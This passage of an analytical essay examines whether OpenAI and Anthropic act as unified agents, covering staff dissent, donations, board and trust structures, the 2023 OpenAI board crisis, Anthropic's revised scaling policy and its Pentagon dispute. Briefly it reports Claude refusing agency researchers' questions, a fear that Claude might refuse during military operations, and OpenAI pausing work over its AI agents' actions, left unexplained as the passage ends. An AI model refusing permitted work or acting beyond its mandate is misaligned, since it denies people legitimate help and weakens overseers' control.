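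Jensen could correctly answer that the board is maximising something after all, since the best option can be given four points, the next best three, and so on. But the points only record the order. (If options vary continuously, a strict order of priority may be impossible to represent with points, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954, though it still ranks any two options.) Purposeful action requires a consistent ranking of the options, but not one good, such as market value, that everything else serves.

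Jensen's argument about the drawbacks of having many goals has better support. *Content and process* cites a study by Obloj and Sengul (2020), which found that the more goals firms pursued at once, the less likely they were to improve on any particular one, except revenue and margins. His warning about accountability also holds if the board can change the order of its goals whenever it likes. A board that puts testing first in December and the insurer first in February can justify whatever it does. *Content and process* criticizes research on taking goals in turn for assuming that priorities are stable and undisputed, whereas Cyert and March hold that the groups in a firm dispute its priorities.

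### Resignations and an open letter

The coalition view needs more than individual disagreement. It needs groups that last, with aims of their own and some power to pursue them.

Several researchers gave public warnings when they left AI companies in 2026. Early in the year Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote in his farewell post that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (The Decoder, *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*). Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned the same week, according to Scripps News. She objected to plans for advertising in ChatGPT because it could give OpenAI a reason to steer users in ways that nobody understands. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that the company and its competitors were building self-improving systems that could destroy humanity.

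A resignation is good evidence of what one person thought but weak evidence about the company. Departures make dissent look more common than it is, because people who are content with their employer do not write essays about staying. Departures can also understate dissent, because others who share the worry may keep quiet to protect their jobs or shares. Coxon's colleagues who stayed agreed with him in public, which is more telling than his resignation. Hindustan Times reports that Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

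Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which she mentions among letters signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A letter is better evidence of a group than a string of resignations, because the signatories acted together and most presumably meant to keep their jobs. But the total doesn't show what share of any one company signed. Anthropic alone had more than 5,000 employees by November, so even if every signatory had worked there, most of its staff might not have signed. The signatories also came from rival firms, so the letter is at least as much evidence of worries shared across the profession as of a faction in any one company.

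### What the donations show

Political donations are less open to exaggeration, because donors spend their own money and federal law requires committees to report it. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) used federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The recipients below all favoured stricter rules for AI or supported candidates who did. Alex Bores and Scott Wiener are state legislators who promoted AI safety bills and ran for Congress, and the other three are political committees.

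| Recipient | OpenAI employees | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails Alliance | $205,000 from 2 people | No figure |
| Public First | No figure | $2.2 million from 5 people |
| Dream NYC | $200,000 from 1 person | $790,000 from 1 person |
| Alex Bores | $86,000 from 16 people | $254,000 from 45 people |
| Scott Wiener | $93,000 from 17 people | $200,000 from 34 people |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, so he and these employees were on the same side. At OpenAI, researchers were giving money to support Bores while Leading the Future's network spent $6 million against him. Mission Local, the news site that published the count, calls this a schism.

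The word is a little strong for these figures. The OpenAI column totals $584,000, and more than two-thirds of that came from two gifts by one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven current employees gave to Guardrails Alliance. But the filings she cites name only two of them, and the claim about the others comes from the group itself, which has an interest in advertising their support.

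Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* explains that the filings may also list the wrong employer for a donor. One person was listed under OpenAI for $17,500 of donations after moving to Anthropic in 2024. The count also leaves out anyone whose gifts total less than $200. Transformer adds that many of the largest donors at OpenAI seem to work on AI safety. This suggests a group with a common role and aim, though probably a small one.

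### A reported split at Anthropic

Anthropic's staff can agree about donations and still disagree about the company. For example, a researcher and her chief executive can both want stricter laws while she thinks he is building the technology too fast.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. On 19 November, the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. Nolan's sources on life inside the company are three former employees and two people familiar with it, which shows that some insiders were worried but not how many. The harshest criticism she quotes comes from Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". He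 is describing a dispute between Anthropic and the wider safety movement, which would put outside pressure on the company even if every employee were content. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of putting safety at the centre.

### Persuasion or bargaining

This dissent does not by itself count against a company's agency, since List and Pettit expect members of a group agent to disagree. It supports the coalition view only if the company's policies depend on which of its groups are strongest. Curi has the most relevant evidence. Researchers and other employees told her they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI investor said that the heads of AI companies must embrace regulation to keep their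 best researchers, which is almost exactly what Cyert and March meant by a side payment in the form of policy.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that debate inside the company is healthy but that the speed of technological progress drives its policy. On this account, the researchers won the argument because they had good evidence. Both explanations may be partly true, and for now they predict the same conduct. If skilled researchers became easy to replace, a policy that the company adopted to keep them would weaken, but one that it adopted for good reasons should survive.

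The researchers' power has limits. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, and Curi treats this as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate. But OpenAI said the three had broken its trust, and a company with no factions might dismiss people for that too.

### Competing motives within a person

Defenders of corporate agency can reply that people are coalitions too. A man may want to finish his novel, see his children and earn more money, and never settle how much each is worth. Much like Cyert and March's firms, he copes by writing on weekdays and seeing his children at weekends, and by accepting a salary that covers the rent, and sometimes a windfall spares him a hard choice. People still regard him as an agent. Sharma wrote that he had seen pressure to set values aside both in himself and within Anthropic.

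This reply answers the unqualified claim that an agent needs goals that fit together. If people can be agents while their priorities are unsettled, so can companies. It also shows that a company does not lose its agency just because it deals with revenue one month and safety the next.

The comparison fails because the members of a company are agents and a person's motives are not. A safety team can hide a test result from the board to get its way. People can deceive themselves, but one motive does not deliberately mislead another. Members can also leave and start a rival company, which a motive cannot do. The seven founders of Anthropic had all worked at OpenAI, and several former employees told Nolan that they left mainly because they did not trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously. And when a faction does wrong, its members can be blamed, whereas a person who gives in to greed is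 the only one responsible.

A person also has only one body. The novelist can't be at his desk and at the playground at the same time, so he ends up doing one or the other, even if he never decides which. A company acts through thousands of people, so its sales department can work towards a release in March while its safety team works towards one in May. Unless someone has the power to change one of those plans, nothing forces the company to choose between them until the day of the release.

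## Whether anyone has the final decision at OpenAI and Anthropic

When a safety team and a sales department are working towards different release dates, somebody needs the authority to change one of the plans. In most companies the board of directors has that authority, because it can overrule any department and dismiss the chief executive. But a board can have this authority without any rule about whether a contract or a testing policy matters more. The choice then depends on who sits on the board and who can remove them.

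### What Delaware law requires of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, lists on its cover three things its directors must balance: the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

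The statute does not weight or rank these interests. In the hypothetical release case, the board could release the model because the revenue will pay for safer models later, or delay it because the insurer's clients would bear the risk. Either decision could satisfy the law. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no personal stake in the decision, and choose something that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board that never asked for the test results would be at legal risk, but one that read them carefully and released the model anyway probably would not.

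Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, so about 24,100 of them would be enough. The directors must consider the interests of the insurer's clients, but those clients could not sue on this ground.

The duty to balance therefore allows for safety but does not rank it first. A company can add its own ranking, as OpenAI has done for one class of decisions.

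### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic has divided its shares into five classes, mainly to separate ownership from control.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% on matters put to stockholders generally |
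| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, whom the company describes as financially disinterested. The trustees choose their own successors. One of them is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. When he was appointed, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company.

In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, worked out who had elected each director as of 7 October, before the share sale. The board had seven seats. Common stockholders had elected chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, and preferred stockholders had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The seventh seat, also the trust's to fill, had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned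 in May.

Anthropic had announced in April that directors appointed by the trust were now a majority, but in October, with that seat empty, they were three out of six. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Under that rule, Dario Amodei would have had the final decision if the trust's three directors had voted against the other three.

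Accounts of the trust's seats still differ. Kingston, a business ethicist, asks whether the trust really elects a majority and answers "Kinda". The newsletter thezvi, which went through the October filing in detail, calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, describing the final prospectus, says the trust generally elects a majority of the *authorised* seats. The trust has a majority of the votes only when it fills enough of those seats.

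The trust also has less power over decisions than over directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, it cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can remove its directors and elect others who might. It advises the company's leaders on major decisions, and loops found that it must receive advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. If the board approved a release the trustees thought reckless, the trustees would have to replace directors and hope the new ones acted in time.

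### The founders' share

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the registration statement and finds that the first did not require the trust to share control with the founders. A later draft added that requirement, with no expiry date.

Anthropic issued the single Class F share to Founder LLC, whose members are the seven founders. That share has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. Those matters include the election of every director whom the trust does not elect. On a board of seven, the trust would elect four directors and the founders' share could decide the other three.

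Each founder has one vote on how to use the share. A majority normally decides, so any four of the seven control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If there is no majority, Libnanews says, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, subject to a quorum. The Amodeis cannot win a founders' vote alone. Because a different four founders could decide each question, the founders as a group could contradict themselves in the way List and Pettit's theorem describes.

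The founders also own a large part of the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, drawing on the amended prospectus, lists founder holdings that total about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including certain stock options. At the offering price, these would be worth about $141 billion before any cost of exercising the options. The trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. The founders may care about the mission just as much as the trustees do, but their shareholdings give outsiders less assurance that profit won't influence them.

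The arrangement can end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day period then begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. The trust would keep its own share, and Class A holders would elect the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, which would make it harder for investors to replace many directors at once.

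### Who can overrule the trust

In May, Fried and Reiter (2026) wrote in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss its trustees. They call this power a "kill switch", and Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". In October, loops found no such power in the company's charter. The only relevant clause allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock if the trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. He inferred that the kill switch must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published at the time.

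The registration statement seems to have moved this power towards people inside the company. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees vote through their Class E shares, which thezvi says they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares expire when the founders' share does. According to Libnanews, the trust's share in the final prospectus still has conditions for amendment separate from those that end the founders' share.

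If thezvi is right, outside investors who dislike a cautious trust can't remove it on their own. This arrangement protects well against pressure for quick profits, but it makes the trust a weaker check on the founders. The trust would matter most in a dispute with them, yet they could then remove it with enough support from employees, whom the company pays.

Investors without votes can still apply pressure. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, though Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. If the board delayed a model and the company missed such a target, the company would have to find the money elsewhere. The board would still have the authority to delay the model, but using it could be very expensive.

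Anthropic therefore has a procedure for reaching a decision. The board decides, the trust can change most of the board, and others may be able to overrule the trust. This procedure ranks the people who decide, but it does not rank a testing policy above a contract. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

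### Who speaks for Anthropic in Claude's constitution

Anthropic has also had to tell its AI models what counts as its decision. Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct the company wants Claude to have. Under the constitution, if those with authority over Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say by default. The company bases this on its legal responsibility for Claude, not on any claim to special wisdom.

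An engineer who tries to retrain Claude without authorisation is not acting for Anthropic, even if she works there and has the passwords. Under the constitution, Claude should also be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from the company. French's recognition rules work in much the same way.

Under the constitution, an official decision can still be wrong. Claude may refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing, and it must not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution also doesn't set out how the official processes work, so if the trust's directors and the founders each claimed to speak for Anthropic, somebody would have to settle the matter from the charter. The constitution is good evidence that Anthropic thinks of itself as having one voice, but weaker evidence that it always has one.

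### OpenAI's foundation and the rule on safety

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The foundation controls OpenAI Group regardless of the size of its stake, because it alone appoints the directors and it can remove them.

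The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the nonprofit, negotiated conditions before they allowed the change. In her statement of no objection, Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set out a rule that does not apply to Anthropic's directors. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not stockholders' financial interests. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, reached a parallel agreement with the company.

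The foundation's safety and security committee can also halt the release of a model, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board and attends the company's board only as an observer. His separation from the company's board matters because the two boards had nearly the same members in October 2025, so foundation directors who used their power to dismiss the company's directors would mostly have been dismissing themselves. The conditions required at least two of the foundation's directors to be off the company's board within a year.

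The rule ranks commitments, but someone must first decide whether a question is about safety. Suppose OpenAI froze hiring on its safety team. The board could call that a budget decision and balance it against profit, even though the freeze might leave the next model untested. List and Pettit showed that whoever chooses the order of a committee's votes can choose the result, and whoever classifies OpenAI's decisions has a similar power.

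A director could also use the mission to justify considering revenue. She might argue that OpenAI has to earn money to stay at the frontier, and that humanity is better off with OpenAI there than with a less careful rival. The argument isn't absurd, but if it justifies one release, it justifies nearly all of them. The rule can constrain OpenAI only if the board asks what each release would do to people and the committee is willing to stop it.

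OpenAI cannot drop the rule on its own, because the attorneys general are parties to the agreement, but it may be able to negotiate a change. Fortune (2026) quotes a commentator on the company's structure who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement to help it sell shares to the public.

### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's history shows that formal authority can carry little practical power. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision. The other two were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, who lost the chairmanship and then resigned.

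The board had the right to do this. Investors could not elect or remove directors, and OpenAI had warned them in writing to think of their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted to dismiss Altman. Many employees also had a financial reason to want the company to survive, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued it at about $86 billion. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board who stayed.

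Pettit's account of control helps explain what went wrong. A company controls what it does if someone else will carry out a decision when one employee refuses. OpenAI could have replaced one engineer, or fifty, but not nearly all of them over a weekend. So the board could make a decision in the company's name but could not get the company to act on it.

Cyert and March would have expected this result, because researchers and Microsoft had what the company needed, while the directors had only their votes. The directors also weakened their position by giving the staff almost no explanation, so employees had little reason to think the dismissal would make anyone safer. On Rovane's account, the board failed to bring the people it relied on into its reasoning. If it had explained itself, it might still have lost, but probably not in five days. A law firm that later investigated for OpenAI concluded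 that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

The foundation's present power to halt a model is easier to use than the power its predecessor tried to use in 2023, because delaying one release for a stated reason gives employees much less cause to leave than dismissing a popular chief executive does. Halting a model still depends on employees' cooperation.

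### Whether mission guardians do too much or too little

Fried and Reiter, both at Harvard, use OpenAI's crisis to argue that its structure is dangerous. They use the term "mission guardians" for people, such as OpenAI's directors and Anthropic's trustees, whom investors don't choose and who can put the company's mission above investors' returns. Each company raises billions from people who want a profit, then lets guardians decide how much of that profit to give up. Fried and Reiter call this a built-in conflict and think it may be unmanageable.

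They know of only one earlier case of the same kind. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a separate board controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. That board was to protect the brand's "social mission", while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private.

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute led to lawsuits in two countries. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute. In 2022 it gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted, which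 Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

The case is also a clear example of fragmentation. A decision about a licence affects both the social mission and the business, so each side could claim the right to make it, and nobody had the authority to decide between them. Ben & Jerry's announced that the sales would stop, but Unilever made the sales permanent. OpenAI could face a similar dispute over which decisions concern safety, but its foundation can at least replace the directors on the other side.

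Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's old board also caused double trouble. It nearly wiped out investors, and afterwards several of the most safety-minded researchers left and founded possible competitors. This is less certain than the ice-cream case, because nobody knows what those researchers would have done, or whether OpenAI would have been more careful, if the board had kept Altman from the start.

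"Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance" (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, raises the opposite concern, that guardians will do too little. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" in 2017 for how financial pressure can push a company towards profit even if its owners have other values. The note applies the idea to AI developers. It treats employees who hold shares as "superstakeholders", who have unusual power over a company and, in Fried and Reiter's summary, care more about profit than the social mission. The note suggests that drift may be inevitable.

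OpenAI's crisis fits both accounts. The directors acted suddenly, as Fried and Reiter fear, and the people with money and skills reversed the decision, as one would expect from the note. Guardians who overreach and fail so publicly may also become more timid and do too little afterwards.

Fried and Reiter accept that an investors' kill switch makes guardians less able to harm investors but also less able to protect the public. Their evidence that fully protected guardians are risky comes from two companies, one of which lasted twenty years before it failed. Fried has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Fried and Reiter do not claim that guardians always fail, and they admit they don't know whether OpenAI's are good for society.

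The claim that OpenAI and Anthropic have a built-in conflict is right, but conflicting obligations don't show that either company is more than one agent. Most companies controlled by mission-driven bodies avoid this conflict. Patagonia, for example, has no outside investors, and the foundation that controls Novo Nordisk has aims that fit well with profit. OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep choosing between mission and profit.

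### Control by one person or by a parent company

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg clearly has the final decision. He has held about 60% of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the stock, so other shareholders cannot remove him. The Legal 500 reports that a plaintiff in a Delaware court has challenged a change to Meta's shares that would preserve his control.

Such control guarantees that somebody can settle a conflict, but not that he will hear about it or that his decision will be consistent with his last one. A controlling founder could tell the safety team on Monday that it may finish its tests, then promise a customer on Tuesday that the model will ship. Even if everyone obeyed him, the company would be following two conflicting plans.

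His power gives the company unity only if he uses it to find and correct contradictions in its commitments. Even then, the unity may be his rather than the company's, as in any firm that one person controls. A company that depends entirely on one person's good sense could lose that unity if the person leaves or judges badly.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes how ignoring people without votes cost Meta money. The company spent years resisting shareholders who raised concerns about children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns. Nobody could make Zuckerberg listen to the shareholders on this issue, though they might have been wrong on others.

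Google DeepMind is a subsidiary of Alphabet, so Alphabet has the final decision. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure after Google bought the company in 2014, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. If DeepMind's leaders wanted to delay a model and Alphabet wanted to release it, Alphabet could insist. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they could in principle settle the dispute, although neither runs DeepMind. DeepMind may be a well-organised agent in its research and still lack the power to keep a promise about when it will release a model.

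### Which arrangements rank commitments

Suppose each of these companies faced the decision of 20 February, with half the tests unfinished and a contract that requires delivery on 1 March.

Anthropic's directors would have to weigh the interests of the insurer, the investors and the public. If the directors chosen by the trust held a majority on the board and thought the model dangerous, they could vote to delay its release. If they thought the revenue more important, Delaware law would probably let them release it. The trust makes a delay more likely by choosing directors without regard to profit, but it doesn't require one.

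Zuckerberg would decide the ranking of commitments at Meta, and he could change it from week to week. Alphabet would decide DeepMind's ranking, and it has no public benefit duty that would stop it from putting revenue first.

OpenAI's directors would have the clearest instruction. Once they accepted that the fault was a safety issue, they could not consider the penalty clause, the quarter's revenue or the insurer's convenience. If they got this wrong, the foundation's committee could still halt the release. But if they classified the fault as a minor product defect, they could weigh those considerations again.

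Of these structures, only OpenAI's ranks safety above profit in advance, and it does so only for questions that OpenAI's own leaders recognise as questions of safety. OpenAI's history also gives the most reason to doubt whether formal rules will hold. Anthropic has an orderly way of choosing who decides, but whether it puts safety first depends on whom its trustees choose. The trustees have less to gain from a bad decision than most people with power over a company.

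## Whether AI companies keep their commitments when keeping them is costly

Only a company's conduct shows whether it keeps a promise that has become expensive, because its charter just establishes who may decide. If French, List and Pettit are right about companies, a company's decisions should come from a recognised procedure, and its stated reasons should match what it does. It should tell investors and regulators the same thing, and make amends when it breaks a commitment. Rovane would also expect a reason that guided one decision to guide the next, even when that reason has become inconvenient.

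The coalition view predicts that the company's policy will change when a different group becomes the strongest, that its explanations will vary with the audience, and that it will repair a breach only if the injured group has some leverage. Individualists predict no pattern of conduct by the company as such, and would instead ask which executives made each decision and what they stood to gain.

One episode is rarely enough to show which of these views is right. If the company in the hypothetical case keeps its testing policy and pays the insurer's penalty, the board may have judged that safety came first, or the safety team may have threatened to leave. If the company breaks the policy, the sales department may have prevailed, or the board may have learned that the listed tests measured nothing useful. Several episodes are better evidence, especially if the company's reasons stayed the same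 while the balance of power changed from one episode to the next.

### Revising a promise and abandoning it

A company can change a commitment without betraying it. Suppose a woman has promised to drive her neighbour to hospital and learns that her road will flood. If she rings him the night before and books him a taxi that can take another route, she has revised her promise for a good reason. She would have abandoned it if she had left him waiting at his door because she was offered an extra shift at work.

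When a company changes a commitment, one can ask whether its reason for the change would still hold if keeping the commitment were no burden, whether it warned the people who relied on the commitment, and whether the replacement serves the same purpose.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment, first made in September 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to delay training or deployment if the safeguards weren't ready.

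Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ended that pledge on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own. Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Neither condition holds in a close race with even one careless competitor, which is where the old pledge would have set the company back most.

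Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting and had pressed for the change for about a year, gave a fuller defence in his own name. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explains that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach capabilities for which the old policy called for protection against theft by governments. He saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much.

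Karnofsky also thought the pledge was harming the company's judgement. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds could be extremely damaging to Anthropic, so people felt great pressure to conclude that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls, but he felt the pressure himself. Pettit held that a group can pledge an intention but not a belief, and Karnofsky's account suggests that a pledged intention can distort what a group is willing to believe.

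Karnofsky also did not expect a lone pause to alarm anyone into action. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections because it could no longer show that the risk of a model helping novices to make chemical or biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky feared that a company that paused in this "grey zone" would seem to be raising a false alarm.

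Critics reply that Anthropic had encouraged people to rely on the pledge. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic employees, in almost every conversation about the policy, had called it an explicit commitment and invited him to hold the company to it. Zvi Mowshowitz, of the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, asks in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how far the company broke promises and how far it benefited from people's reactions to them. Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if other developers made no similar commitments. But he concedes that people could easily think it had bound itself, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that.

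The company also had another option. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023. It suggested that a developer might carry on if its rivals' progress made the danger unacceptable anyway, provided it told its staff, board and the government that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks that if the company invoked this clause, other developers would mainly learn that they could scrap commitments as soon as these became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy early.

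Anthropic changed the policy openly and before any model had forced a pause, which counts in its favour, but the replacement is weaker. Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals on which it will grade itself. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews to keep staff working towards those goals. That may well produce more safety work than the distant threat of a pause did, but the old pledge was also meant to stop a dangerous model, which the roadmap doesn't do.

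It is harder to say whether the reason would hold if pausing did not disadvantage Anthropic. A pause that lets careless companies take the lead could harm the public as well as Anthropic. But the public would suffer this harm only because Anthropic had fallen behind, so the public-spirited and commercial reasons support the same decision. METR had already discussed careless rivals in 2023, and by Karnofsky's account Anthropic's policy had always allowed for them. That makes the change less surprising, but it also means that Anthropic can't cite these rivals as a new reason for it.

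Anthropic therefore had a serious argument for revising its safety policy, but it had let people treat that policy as a pledge. It owes the people who relied on that pledge more than an explanation. A researcher who turned down another job because of it, for example, cannot undo that decision.

The old policy seems to have made the company more unified while the policy was in force. Anthropic needed work from many teams with different managers and priorities to make its models hard to trick into helping with weapons. Karnofsky believes the teams would have achieved less without a publicly declared goal. Version 3.0 keeps a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant releases and reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy. The hypothetical company had nobody in that job when it signed the insurer's contract.

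The officer and the chief executive also decide together whether a risk assessment is good enough. If their case depends heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

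### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

About a week after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic suffered a heavy penalty for keeping a different commitment. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and the talks failed. On 3 March 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, barred Anthropic's products from the department's supply chain under two statutes.

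Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, with opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the statute behind that designation concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The judge also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

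On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it sufficient that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought this statute required malice as well.

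On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Unless Anthropic wins, contractors that use its models for government work face legal risk.

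The California judge saw the government's action as punishment for public speech, while the appeals court's majority saw it as a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. On either account, Anthropic took the same position in the negotiations as in public. The Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, which it would have had little reason to fear if Anthropic's limits had been only advertising.

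The coalition view can explain the refusal too. If many of Anthropic's researchers would have left over autonomous weapons, giving in could have hurt the company more than losing the contract. The contract was worth only about 1% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that thezvi reports for the third quarter of 2026 alone. But the Pentagon can also stop its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, so Anthropic risked losing more than the contract's value by refusing.

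The two episodes suggest that Anthropic ranks staying among the leading developers above keeping its commitments. It accepted a loss that left it among them, but withdrew a promise that might have made it fall behind. A unified company could hold that ranking consistently and defend it, but a coalition might also arrive at it if every group in the company wanted to stay at the frontier. A decision in which safety required Anthropic to fall behind would be a better test.

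### OpenAI's pauses and the model it shelved

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. OpenAI stopped some of its work that summer, but in response to its AI agents' actions.

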